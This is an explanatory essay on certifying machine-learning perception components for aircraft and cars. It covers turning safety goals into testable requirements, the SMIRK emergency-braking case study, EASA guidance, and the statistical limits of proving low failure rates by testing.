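Listing defeaters, which are doubts about the argument, helps most when they come from people with no stake in approval. The people who wrote the argument may list doubts they can easily answer and miss the most important one, and a list of defeaters can become a formality as easily as a list of claims. The number of defeaters a team has eliminated also does not give a probability of safety. Other researchers have proposed ways to calculate confidence in an argument, but *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents usually support these methods with an example that produces a plausible answer instead of an experiment.

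### Do safety cases work?

There is little evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents. Habli and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows whether most other safety activities are effective and worth their cost either. The 2018 study of practitioners found that little was known even about what safety experts think the benefits and difficulties of safety cases are. Their opinions are useful, but experts who like safety cases may be wrong about what they achieve.

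The main alternative to a safety case, complying with a standard, is no better proven. Graydon and Holloway observe in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that aviation software has a good safety record, but that little is known about whether the standards for safety-critical software "work", or even what that would mean.

Researchers could compare safety cases with process standards fairly directly by planting known faults in the data and tests for a runway network, such as mislabelled corners or a missing type of runway. One group of reviewers would receive a safety case with recorded doubts, and another would receive the records from a process standard. The number of faults each group found would be better evidence about the two approaches than another worked example, but it would not show how many accidents either one prevents.

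## Turning a top-level goal into requirements that can be tested

Goal 4 in the safety case for the landing aid allows the network one dangerous error in 1,000 flight hours. Nobody can test this goal directly, because the network outputs only the positions of four corners in an image, and the goal does not specify which positions are dangerous. Engineers have to turn the goal into limits on pixels, images and sequences of images.

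Researchers disagree about whether meeting testable requirements for each part is enough to achieve a safety goal. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* discusses work by Willers and colleagues, who argue that safety cannot be determined analytically from a network's accuracy figures. Every part could pass its own tests while the system still caused the harm the goal was meant to prevent. The alternative is to test only the complete aircraft, but by then changing the network is expensive, and the team would have to repeat the tests after every change.

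### From the hazard to the test

EASA expects applicants to break the system's functions down "to the lowest level" (objective CO-06) but prescribes no method. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for the first steps, up to describing the conditions in which the network must work. The table below illustrates all the levels for the landing aid, using invented figures. It counts approaches instead of flight hours because the network operates only during landing.

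| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The pilot follows wrong guidance towards the ground |
| Whole system | Misleading guidance appears without a warning on at most 1 in 100,000 approaches |
| Monitor | It misses at most 1 in 100 of the network's wrong outputs |
| Network, performance | It gives wrong outputs on at most 1 in 1,000 approaches |
| Network, robustness | The same limit holds separately for low sun, light rain and a dirty lens |
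| Data | The images cover every declared runway surface, sun height and visibility, and each labelled corner is within 1 pixel of the true one |
| Test | On recorded approaches that the developers never saw, the number of wrong ones stays below a pass mark |

The numbers in the middle rows multiply in the same way as those in Goals 4 and 5 of the safety case: 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000. Here too, the result holds only if the monitor's miss rate applies to the errors this network actually makes.

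The robustness row protects this budget against a change in the mix of conditions, such as an airline's move to northern routes in winter. If the network stays within 1 in 1,000 in each condition separately, its overall rate will stay within 1 in 1,000 for any mix of those conditions. This requires a separate set of test approaches for each condition.

The harder step is to define a wrong output. Suppose the software estimates distance from the runway's apparent width:

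d = f × W / w,

where d is the distance, f the camera's focal length measured in pixels, W the runway's real width and w its width in the image. With f = 2,000 and W = 45 metres, the runway is 90 pixels wide at 1 kilometre. If the network makes it 3 pixels too narrow, the software calculates 1,034 metres, which is 34 metres too far. At 3 kilometres the runway is only 30 pixels wide, and the same 3 pixels produce an error of 333 metres.

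A limit of 3 pixels would allow a distance error ten times as large at long range as at short range. That may be acceptable, since a pilot 3 kilometres out has more time to notice and correct the error. To find out, the engineers have to work out how the display, the autopilot and the pilot use the position at each distance. They then have to set a pixel limit that varies with distance. A fixed limit would be easier to test, but the level of danger it allowed would differ from one distance to another.

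The operating conditions need a similar translation. Objective DA-03 requires the applicant to trace the parameters of the network's ODD to the operating conditions of the whole system. For instance, a visibility of 5 kilometres is useful to a pilot, but in the image it becomes a range of contrast between the runway edge and the grass. Werner and colleagues tried their method on a collision-avoidance system and obtained a more detailed ODD than others had published for the same use. The added detail gives testers more to check, but it does not establish that a network developed from that ODD makes fewer errors.

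### A rate per approach is not a rate per image

Developers usually measure a network's errors image by image. An aircraft flying at 60 metres per second covers the last 3 kilometres in 50 seconds, and a camera that takes ten images per second records 500 images in that time. Dividing the permitted error rate by 500 is a simple but questionable way to set a limit for each image.

This is right only if a single wrong image makes the whole approach wrong and errors in different images are independent. With an error rate of p per image, the chance of at least one error is then

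1 − (1 − p)^500,

which stays below 1 in 1,000 only if p is below about 1 in 500,000. Now suppose the errors cluster completely, so that the network gets either every image of an approach right or every image wrong. In that case p can be as high as 1 in 1,000. The same requirement for the approach leads to image requirements that differ by a factor of 500.

In practice, a single wrong image would probably do no harm, because the landing aid can ignore it. Suppose instead that the guidance misleads the pilot only after ten wrong images in a row, and that the network gets 1 image in 100 wrong. If the errors are independent, a run of ten occurs on about 5 approaches in a billion billion. If they cluster completely, it occurs on 1 approach in 100, ten times the limit.

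A test on separate photographs would give the same result, 1 in 100, for both networks. Real errors are likely to cluster, because successive images show nearly the same scene, and low sun that causes an error in one image will still be there in the next. The requirement therefore has to specify how long an error may last, and the team has to test it on complete approaches. The 500 images from one approach then count as a single observation, so the team needs many more images to gather enough evidence for the budget.

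### SMIRK, from hazards to results

Outsiders can check this type of breakdown in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, because Markus Borg and colleagues published the requirements, code, data and test results. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. It works on country roads without other traffic, in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h and with at most one pedestrian in view. Its radar looks for objects that the car would hit within 4 seconds. When it finds one, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network filters out images that differ too much from the training data. The car brakes only if the filter and a few hand-written rules accept the detection.

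At a workshop, the team identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which could easily be fatal, although the driver can still brake. SMIRK might also brake hard for something that is not a pedestrian, which can be fatal too, and the driver has no chance to counteract it.

One system requirement covers both hazards. SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The team split this into two requirements for the learned component. The component must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios in which the radar predicts a collision within 4 seconds, and it must reject false detections that do not resemble the training data. Under these two are six performance requirements, four robustness requirements (covering posture, size, appearance and the declared conditions generally) and 20 data requirements. For example, the images must show pedestrians at every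 distance from 10 to 100 metres, and a box drawn around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger than necessary. The team adapted an earlier set of requirements in which some of the data only had to be "sufficient", and deliberately replaced that word with something more specific.

A reader can trace the wording of the requirements from the hazards to the tests, but cannot trace the numerical limits in the same way. The team took its minimum accuracy of 93% from an example in the AMLAS guidance and then checked that SMIRK could meet it. The paper does not derive this minimum, or the 7% limit on missed pedestrians, from an acceptable number of injuries. That is understandable for a research system that will never go on the road. A manufacturer would need to derive the limits this way, because a system can miss well under 7% of pedestrians and still be unsafe.

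For the tests, the team simulated 4,928 scenarios with pedestrians and 100 with simple shapes such as cones and cubes. It used three adult figures for development, two others for internal tests and another three for the final verification: a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. Engineers who had not helped develop the model carried out the verification.

| What the team measured | Limit | Network alone | Network with filter |
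|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network also located pedestrians to within 13 centimetres, under the limit of 50, and it was fast enough. The verification team concluded that SMIRK met every requirement.

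The last row contradicts this. The requirement is that 99% of five-image sequences contain no more than one miss, so at most 1% may fail, but the test allowed 3%. With the filter on, 2.3% of sequences failed, which passes the test but breaks the requirement. Such mistakes are easy to make when a limit passes through several documents, which is a good reason to have someone compare the final tests with the original wording.

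The same row is evidence that errors cluster. Without the filter, the network missed the pedestrian in about 0.14% of the images within 80 metres. If those misses had been independent, about 0.002% of the sequences would have contained two or more. The actual share was roughly 70 times higher, even in a simulator with almost no variation in weather or scenery.

The first row understates the detector's performance because the team divided correct detections by all images, including the roughly 4% without a pedestrian. Even a perfect detector would have scored only about 96%. The table also understates the problem of false detections, because almost all the images contain a pedestrian, which leaves few opportunities to brake for something else. About half of the network's 330 false detections were pyramids. Relative to the images without a pedestrian, that is an error rate of nearly 3%, compared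 with the 0.21% in the table. The filter removed all the false detections of shapes, so the full system did much better on these tests.

### A filter that rejected the construction worker

The filter also raised the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. Most of the new misses were of the construction worker. In the published counts for each figure, misses of the construction worker rose from 54 to 2,600, misses of the businesswoman from 74 to 87, and misses of the child from 4,126 to 4,329.

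All the additional misses happened at close range. If the three figures appeared equally often within 50 metres, as the scripted scenarios imply, SMIRK missed the construction worker in about 9% of those images, which is above the 7% limit. The team separately checked the requirements for children, whom it considered the most difficult group, and found that SMIRK met them. The team's log of known errors lists distant children, partly hidden pedestrians and the filter's weakness at close range, but not the construction worker.

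The filter probably rejected the worker because he does not appear in the development images, and the filter is required to reject unfamiliar images. The two requirements for the learned component therefore conflict whenever a pedestrian looks unlike the training data. Each requirement seems reasonable alone, and the conflict appears only in the combined results for one type of pedestrian. SMIRK also keeps rejecting an object once the filter has rejected it, so a single bad image can prevent braking for the rest of the encounter.

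Tests of the complete system did not reveal the problem. The team chose 25 pedestrian scenarios from 2,430 possible combinations of distance, speed, angle and appearance, so that every pair of values occurred at least once. SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in all 25. Only four featured the construction worker. If the filter had a 9% chance of blocking the brakes in each of those, SMIRK would still pass all four about 69% of the time.

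In two of the 25 scenarios, the car still hit the pedestrian. One pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 58 km/h, and the brakes barely slowed it before the impact. In the other scenario, the car slowed from 40 to 11 km/h before the impact. The network had recognised both pedestrians immediately, so a stricter requirement on it would not have helped. SMIRK met the system requirement, which was to start braking. An objective about injuries would have led the engineers to consider lower speeds or an earlier warning as well.

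The team acknowledges that results from one simulator may not carry over to another, or to a real road, and that it gave every pedestrian the same radar signature. It claims to have sufficient evidence that the learned component is safe within the declared conditions. Its own counts do not fully support this claim, because of the broken sequence requirement and the construction worker.

### How ISO/PAS 8800 organises the derivation

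When the SMIRK team wrote its safety case, an international standard on AI in cars was still in preparation. ISO published it in 2024 as ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles – Safety and artificial intelligence*. ISO can issue a PAS, or publicly available specification, faster than a full standard.

Engineers start with the safety requirements assigned to the AI system during vehicle-level work under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. They define the range of inputs for which the system must meet these requirements. Then they look for weaknesses typical of learned components that could lead to a violation, such as poor performance on new scenes or oversensitivity to small changes in an image. From these weaknesses they derive AI safety requirements for the design, the data and the measures taken during operation.

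If analysis or testing shows that the AI system cannot meet its share, the engineers work back up the breakdown and revise the requirements or change the rest of the vehicle, for example by adding a sensor or restricting where the function may operate. For SMIRK, they would ask why the filter rejects the construction worker. They could then add workers to the training images, let the radar override the filter at close range, or accept more false braking, each of which changes a different level of the breakdown.

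Like ISO 21448, the specification leaves numerical limits, such as SMIRK's 7%, to the manufacturer.

### Average accuracy and danger

The filter reduced the share of pedestrians that SMIRK detected across all distances only from 97.9% to 96.5%, but it made misses within 50 metres almost 18 times as frequent. The overall share changed little because most of the original misses were of distant children, beyond the 80 metres at which the requirements apply. An accuracy score counts a pedestrian missed at 90 metres the same as one missed at 25 metres.

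A simple calculation shows how different they are. Suppose a car travels at 70 km/h, brakes at a = 8 m/s² and starts braking as soon as the network reports a pedestrian. With v for its speed, d for the distance to the pedestrian and s for the distance it covers before braking starts, it reaches the pedestrian at a speed u given by

u² = v² − 2a(d − s),

or stops in time if the right-hand side is zero or negative. At ten images per second, each missed image adds almost 2 metres to s. If the pedestrian is 90 metres away, the network can miss ten images in a row and the car still stops with more than 45 metres to spare. If the pedestrian is 25 metres away, one missed image leads to an impact at about 11 km/h and ten lead to an impact at about 61 km/h.

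A component's score can overstate danger as well as understate it. The SMIRK team counted a detection as false if the network's box overlapped too little with the true one. Many of these detections were of real children far away, for whom braking would have been correct.

One remedy is to weight each error by its effect on driving. Philion, Kar and Fidler proposed such a measure in 2020. It runs the planner, the software that chooses the car's path, once with the objects that are really there and once with the objects the network detected. Errors that barely change the path hardly affect the score, but a missed pedestrian makes it much worse if the planner drives straight on where it would have stopped.

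Scoring the network by how much its errors change the planned path comes closer to measuring what matters, but the score also depends on the planner. A planner that gave little weight to cyclists would barely change its path when the network missed one, so the network would score well despite the error. A change of path may also be harmless, for instance when the car passes an obstacle on the left instead of the right. Engineers would need to recalculate the scores whenever they updated the planner, and would still have to decide which score is good enough.

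*CODEI* (2025), a method for designing a vehicle's perception and decision-making together, keeps ordinary error rates but makes them more specific. It expresses a detector's performance as the probability of missing an object that is present and the probability of reporting one that is not. Both depend on the object's type, size and appearance, and on environmental conditions such as the weather. Each is given as a confidence interval, which engineers can compare with what the decision-making software needs. For example, they could require a much lower miss rate for a nearby pedestrian in rain than for a distant parked car.

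This second approach seems easier to defend as a safety requirement, because an assessor can see and challenge each limit, whereas a planner-based score combines everything into one number. The planner-based score is more useful for finding the errors that deserve attention. Neither approach solves clustered errors unless the engineers also measure how long the errors last.

### Requirements taken from human eyesight

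Another way to set a limit is to measure how much an image can deteriorate before people start making mistakes. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) argues that a network that replaces human sight should cope with any image change that people can cope with. This gives a testable robustness requirement that doesn't depend on a risk target.

Hu and colleagues selected eight kinds of image change that could cause an accident, including frost, blur, and altered brightness or contrast. For each kind, they made 1,000 pairs of original and altered photographs. About 2,000 people viewed photographs for a fifth of a second each and answered whether they showed a car, with five people judging each photograph. The researchers measured the amount of visible change on a scale from 0 to 1 and looked for the point at which human accuracy dropped significantly.

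For frost, that point was 0.84. A network's average accuracy on images with frost up to 0.84 must therefore be at least as high as on the originals. A second requirement is that the network should give the same answer before and after the change. People stayed consistent up to 0.91. Testers can check a network's consistency without knowing the right answers.

Hu and colleagues tested 13 image-recognition networks, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. The shortfall was often small. ResNet50, a widely used network, fell from 99.6% to 99.1% accuracy with frost. Losses were larger on a collection of small, blurry photographs, where one network fell from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed. Hu and colleagues point out that nobody had trained these networks for the full range of changes that people tolerate, so the failures do not show that the requirements cannot be met.

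The method turns "robust to frost" into something that a test team can check, with a number that comes from an experiment instead of a guess. One weakness is that the requirement compares a network only with itself, so a network that is poor on clear images can pass by being equally poor on frosty ones. Hu and colleagues explain the definition with an example in which a network gets one third of the images right both before and after the change, and so satisfies the accuracy requirement. Engineers would have to add a minimum level of accuracy, and to set it they would again have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

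The threshold could also fall if more people took part in the experiment, because a smaller drop in accuracy would then be statistically significant. It depends on the photographs too. For frost, it was 0.84 on ordinary photographs and 0.61 on the small, blurry ones. Results were stable within one collection, where two random selections of 60% of the images produced much the same curves. But a manufacturer that changed its camera might have to repeat the experiment.

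For the runway network, pilots could replace the volunteers. They would probably recognise a runway through a frosty window in a fifth of a second, but they could not mark its corners to within 3 pixels in that time. Human eyesight is therefore a reasonable standard for detecting the runway but a poor one for measuring its position accurately. It is also of little use as a standard in low cloud, where the aid is meant to help pilots who cannot see enough.

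### Parts of the goal that resist specification

Some learned components have a complete specification. ACAS X, a system that advises pilots how to avoid a collision, looks up its advice in a table calculated in advance. The table takes up so much memory that engineers have tried to compress it with neural networks. Because the original table gives the required output for every entry, they can check the network against it and find every mistake. Werner and colleagues describe a hybrid design, called Safety Net, that reduces the memory needed while keeping the compressed table correct. The requirement to match the original table covers everything the network must do, although the advice is only as good as that table.

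No such data exist for what a runway looks like. The engineers can specify the permitted error for a runway in a labelled photograph, but they cannot list everything else that might resemble one, such as a canal, a motorway or a row of greenhouses. The SMIRK team met the same problem with pedestrians. Its simulator contained only what the team had put there, so five simple shapes had to represent every other object on the road. How to write data requirements for such counterexamples in a simulator remains an open question, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*.

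Some requirements only repeat the goal. One of SMIRK's robustness requirements is that the component perform as required in all situations the car may encounter within the declared conditions. The team tested this on groups of images they considered important, divided by distance, speed, visibility, sex and age. That is sensible, but passing supports a claim only about those groups, not about "all situations". EASA has a similar difficulty with the absence of "unintended behaviour", which it names among the main challenges for its guidance. The requirement also covers behaviours that nobody has thought of, and a tester would not know to look for those.

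Pilots' responses to the network are also hard to express as a requirement on it. After 200 good landings, a pilot may look out of the window less often, which makes the same corner error more dangerous even though the network's measured performance hasn't changed. Engineers can test pilots in a simulator, but a session of a few hours is unlikely to reproduce the trust that builds up over a year.

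Engineers can at least specify how a system should respond to unfamiliar scenes. For example, they might require the landing aid to remove its guidance within one second when the image differs too much from the training data. A team can test this on scenes kept out of training, without listing every possible scene. The construction worker example shows why such a requirement also needs a limit on how often the system may withdraw when it is needed. The team has to check that limit separately for each group of people or type of runway that the training data might have left out.

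## Can tests show that a risk target is met?

The runway network may give wrong outputs on at most 1 in 1,000 approaches, and the whole landing aid may mislead the pilot without warning on at most 1 in 100,000. The developers can check whether the system meets these limits by running it on new approaches and counting the failures. A short calculation gives the number of approaches they need. For the stricter limit, it is so large that engineers have argued since the early 1990s about what such tests can prove.

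### Counting approaches without a failure

Suppose the network fails on each approach with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n approaches without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The developers have seen no failures and want to know how large p could still be, so they look for the value at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

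p ≈ 3/n.

If a test of length n has no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/n. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 1 in 20 tests of that length would have no failures.

About 3,000 failure-free approaches therefore support a claim of 1 in 1,000, and about 300,000 support a claim of 1 in 100,000. A test aircraft flying ten approaches a day would need ten months for the first claim and 82 years for the second.

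The network also has to fail much less often than the limit allows to have a good chance of passing. A network that fails on average once in 1,000 approaches has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 without a failure, and one that fails once in 10,000 has a 74% chance. A test plan can allow one failure, but the developers then need about 4,700 approaches to support the same claim.

Testing the monitor separately would avoid the 300,000 approaches only if the developers could create artificial errors that are as hard to catch as real ones. If the monitor caught 300 network errors out of 300, the same rule would support a miss rate of 1 in 100. But a network that errs once in 1,000 approaches needs about 300,000 approaches to produce 300 real errors.

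### When the rule gives the wrong answer

It is easy to run many tests that are not independent. Suppose the 3,000 approaches consist of 100 at each of 30 runways, and the network either always succeeds or always fails at a given runway. The developers then have only 30 independent observations, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000.

The test approaches also have to come from the same mix of conditions as later use. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of the MLEAP research project, gives an example of what happens otherwise. A consortium of Airbus Protect and two partners examined systems that transcribe radio conversations between pilots and air traffic controllers. It aimed for a word error rate (the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken) of 10% or less.

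| Speech model | Error rate on Airbus recordings | Error rate on recordings from another collection, ATCO2 |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus's own model | 11.43% | 91.05% |
| Large model A, as published | 43.70% | 45.54% |
| Large model A, after further training on Airbus data | 15.13% | 28.75% |
| Large model B, as published | 34.63% | 36.27% |
| Large model B, after further training on Airbus data | 14.76% | 29.85% |

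Airbus had recorded its data only at French airports. The other collection contained different accents, recording equipment and place names, and Airbus's model was nearly useless on it. A larger test on French recordings would have made the figure of 11.43% more precise without revealing the problem. The two large models, which had been trained on other recordings, lost much less accuracy, although none of the models reached the target.

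The rule also applies only to the exact model that the team tested. If the developers find a failure, retrain the network and test it on the same approaches again, a run without failures is weak evidence, because they used those approaches to improve the network. EASA warns that going back to the data or training after a test may invalidate the test set, requiring the applicant to collect a new one. On a strict reading, the count restarts from zero after even a small update to a model in service.

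Finally, the test has to detect every failure. On a clear day, a pilot may not notice a 40-metre error in a landing aid's position estimate, because the pilot is looking at the runway. The test therefore needs an independent record of the aircraft's position that is more accurate than the landing aid's.

### Targets that no test can reach

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, showed that this arithmetic makes aviation's strictest targets infeasible to confirm by testing. The table below applies the 3/n rule to the three probability objectives for large aeroplanes, assuming a test fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

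| Failure condition | Permitted rate per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the test fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 1 year |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 100 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 10,000 years |

Butler and Finelli also considered whether developers could combine several independently written versions of a program, each with a modest failure rate. The combined rate would be tiny if the versions failed independently. But showing that they fail independently takes about as much testing as showing the combined rate directly.

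Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate and revises it as results arrive. For an assessor who begins with no view at all, the chance that a system with n failure-free trials will complete another m without failure is about

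n / (n + m).

After 3,000 approaches without a failure, the chance of another 3,000 without one is therefore about 50%, and the chance of another 300,000 is about 1%. Littlewood and Strigini also looked at evidence from good development practice, earlier products and mathematical proof, but found none that could close so large a gap.

Road testing has the same difficulty, although people accept far more deaths on roads than in aircraft. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) started from the US rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the cars' actual death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are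 much more frequent, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no worse.

The runway network can still be tested against its own limit of 1 in 1,000. The difficulty arises when someone wants to claim a very low rate from tests alone. EASA currently does not accept learned components above level C, the level for major failure conditions, which is close to the point where testing becomes impractical. EASA set that restriction for other reasons, but the arithmetic suggests that experience with a few approved products will not be enough to justify lifting it.

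### From measured error to error in operation

Ordinary aviation software needs no failure rate, but EASA asks for numbers on learned components when the safety assessment is quantitative. It has proposed two means of compliance for obtaining them.

Under SA-01-7, the applicant's performance measurements should conservatively estimate how often each failure mode of the AI/ML constituent occurs. The applicant therefore has to define failures in terms of the hazard. For the landing aid, this means counting the approaches on which its guidance was dangerous, since an average error in pixels does not convert into a probability.

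SA-01-8 deals with the difference between performance during development and performance in use. EASA calls the error measured on the training data the in-sample error, E_in, and the expected error in operation the out-of-sample error, E_out. The distance between them is the generalisation gap. If theory or tests can limit the gap to ε, then

E_out ≤ E_in + ε.

Suppose the network gives dangerous guidance on 2 in 10,000 training approaches and the gap is at most 3 in 10,000. The safety assessment would use the sum, 5 in 10,000, which is within the limit of 1 in 1,000. If the gap could be as large as 20 in 10,000, the assessment would use 22 in 10,000, which exceeds the limit, with the same measured error. EASA then expects the applicant either to constrain the training so that a tighter bound applies or to change the rest of the system.

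In EASA's worked example, the applicant next analyses how the conventional software behind the network changes the failure probabilities. For instance, the landing aid may ignore single bad frames. The applicant also looks for regions of the ODD where errors concentrate and responds with restrictions, changes to the architecture or a protective layer. This search is essential because the bound covers only the average over all inputs. An average failure rate of 5 in 10,000 could come entirely from a condition that makes up 1% of approaches, in which case the network would fail on 1 in 20 of them.

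The method is sensible, and it at least requires the applicant to state a margin. But EASA concedes in a footnote that relating probabilities in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging and needs further investigation. The method also depends on finding a value of ε small enough to be useful.

### Why the bounds are so loose

The classic way to limit the gap goes back to Vapnik and Chervonenkis in 1971. In the version that EASA gives, with probability at least 1 − δ over the possible training sets,

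gap < √[ (d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N ],

where N is the number of independent training examples and d is the VC dimension, which measures how many different patterns the type of model can fit. More data make the bound tighter. A more flexible model makes it looser, because such a model could have memorised its training examples without learning anything general.

For common neural networks, d is at least of the order of the number of weights. If a fairly small network with d = 1 million is trained on 10 million independent images and δ is 5%, the right-hand side is 0.55, so the error in operation could be up to 55 percentage points higher than in training. To reduce this limit to 1 in 1,000, the developers would need about 17 trillion images.

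The network's real gap is probably far smaller than the bound, because the formula has to hold for every possible mix of inputs and for every network of that type, including the worst one the training could have produced. In its first joint study with Daedalean (2020), EASA reports that the bounds for large models are often too large unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of training data.

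The MLEAP project then tried several bounds on aviation tasks. For the speech models, one type of which had more than 314 million adjustable weights, the bounds were vacuous before and after training. A vacuous bound is so high that it excludes nothing, such as an error rate of at most 100%. Under another EASA objective, LM-14, the applicant should check the promised bound against the test data, but a vacuous bound always passes this check. Airbus's speech model satisfied its bound and still failed on the other recordings. The consortium concluded that a bound submitted under LM-04 has to be tight enough to be useful.

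Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues report in *MLEAP*, the project's executive summary, that results were better for moderately sized networks, where some bounds were precise. They could not draw a definite conclusion for deep networks. Networks that interpret camera images are usually deep, so the better results for smaller networks are of little help for the landing aid.

A newer family of results, called PAC-Bayes bounds, has made some progress by replacing d with a measure of how far training has moved the network from a starting point chosen before anyone saw the data. In *Non-Vacuous Generalisation Bounds for Shallow Neural Networks*, Biggs and Guedj obtained meaningful PAC-Bayes bounds for certain networks with a single hidden layer, which they call a partial solution. A bound that is meaningful in their sense can still be far above 1 in 1,000. *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds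 Using Formal Verification Results* (2024) describes the best current bounds as loose for deployed models and of limited use for judging a model in a given ODD.

In the meantime, EASA accepts test-based bounds that do not depend on the model's complexity, but these require a large test set in addition to the training data. The 3/n rule is one such bound, since it does not include the number of weights. An applicant with a deep network therefore still has to count failure-free approaches, under the same assumptions as before.

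### Starting from what is already known

Developers usually have knowledge about a network beyond its test results. They can include this knowledge in a Bayesian calculation, which may greatly reduce the number of tests needed.

Suppose that, after reviewing the data and the training, an assessor sees a 90% chance that the landing aid misleads the pilot on 1 in 100,000 approaches and a 10% chance that it does so on 1 in 1,000. The probability that it never misleads the pilot in 3,000 approaches is 97% at the lower rate and 5% at the higher rate. If the test has that result, the assessor can be 99.4% sure of the lower rate after a hundredth of the approaches that the 3/n rule requires.

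Now suppose the assessor assigns the 10% to a rate of 1 in 20,000 instead, which is still five times too high. At that rate, there would be an 86% chance of 3,000 clean approaches, so the assessor's confidence rises only from 90% to 91%. The test raised confidence more in the first calculation because the assessor had already excluded the excessive rates that it could not detect.

The Bayesian reply is mathematically correct, but the dispute is then about where the 90% comes from. Learning assurance is the obvious source, but nobody has established what failure rate a given amount of it produces. Prior evidence seems most trustworthy when it comes from measurements, such as the record of an earlier version with the same cameras and similar training data, but someone must still justify how much of that record applies to the new version.

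### Choosing harder tests

Ordinary flying is an inefficient way to find rare errors, because most approaches are easy. Suppose 1 landing in 100 has low sun on a wet runway. A team that seeks out this condition can collect 3,000 such approaches, but it would need 300,000 ordinary approaches to encounter as many. If none of the 3,000 produces a failure, the condition adds at most 1 in 100,000 to the overall failure rate.

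The other 99% of landings still need their own evidence. Showing through tests alone that they contribute no more than 1 in 100,000 would again take about 300,000 approaches. Scenario-based testing therefore saves effort to the extent that the developers already know where the errors are. It is a very good way to check whether a suspected cause is real, but a poor way to rule out causes that nobody has suspected.

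A simulator can supply 300,000 approaches in a weekend, but the results apply only to the simulated world. If glare from a wet hangar roof causes an error on 1 real approach in 1,000 and the simulator leaves out that glare, ten million simulated approaches will not reveal the error. EASA prefers test data from real operations, with synthetic data added where appropriate, for instance at the edge of what the aircraft can safely fly. EASA makes an exception for networks that imitate an accurate existing model.

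Simulation is more convincing when the team also flies some of the simulated approaches and compares the results. Close agreement on a few hundred flights would show that the simulator is roughly right about common errors. That agreement could not validate a simulated error rate of 1 in 100,000, because a few hundred flights are unlikely to include even one error that rare.

### Releasing the system in stages

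Airlines may be able to fly 300,000 approaches even if a test programme cannot. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft making two approaches a day would complete them in five months. The manufacturer could first release the landing aid for use only when pilots can see the runway, then extend its use as the record of approaches grows.

EASA's guidance already includes some of this. Under objective SA-02, the applicant identifies the data to record in service to spot declining performance and check that the assumptions about the ODD still hold. Under SA-03, the applicant sets target values, thresholds and evaluation periods in advance. EASA suggests updating the original safety assessment with the in-service data, which would gradually replace estimates with observations.

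Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a rough size for each stage. After n failure-free approaches, an assessor with no other evidence should expect a 50% chance of at least one failure during the next n, but only a 9% chance during the next n/10. Small stages therefore limit the exposure but slow the release. A company that updates its network every month may never accumulate a long record for any one version.

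Staged release also produces most of its evidence in the conditions where the system is least needed. Half a million approaches in good weather provide little evidence of how it performs in low cloud. The people on board during the early stages also bear a risk that nobody has yet measured. Exposing them to that risk seems defensible for the landing aid in clear daylight, because the pilot can ignore it, but much less so for a system whose first error could be fatal.

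### What 56.7 million driverless miles show

Driverless taxis are the most advanced example of gathering evidence in service. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), published in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, is a retrospective study of 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody behind the wheel. The researchers divided crashes into eleven types and calculated human crash rates from police-reported crashes and state mileage figures. They counted crashes regardless of who was at fault, as Waymo explains in its summary of the study.

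According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than the human benchmark. They had 96% fewer crashes at intersections and 82% fewer involving cyclists or motorcyclists. The overall improvement did not come at the expense of pedestrians, since there were also 92% fewer crashes involving them.

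The evidence is weaker for more severe injuries. On its website, Waymo gives a human benchmark of 0.21 crashes with serious injury or worse per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about 12 such crashes in 56.7 million miles, and an 85% reduction would leave about 2. Because of chance, a count of 2 could come from a long-run average anywhere from about 0.2 to 7. The true reduction could then be anywhere from 40% to 98%, a clear improvement even at the low end. For deaths, 56.7 million miles is only about a fifth of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. Pulse 2.0's *Waymo* cites company figures for 170 million miles, which would also fall short.

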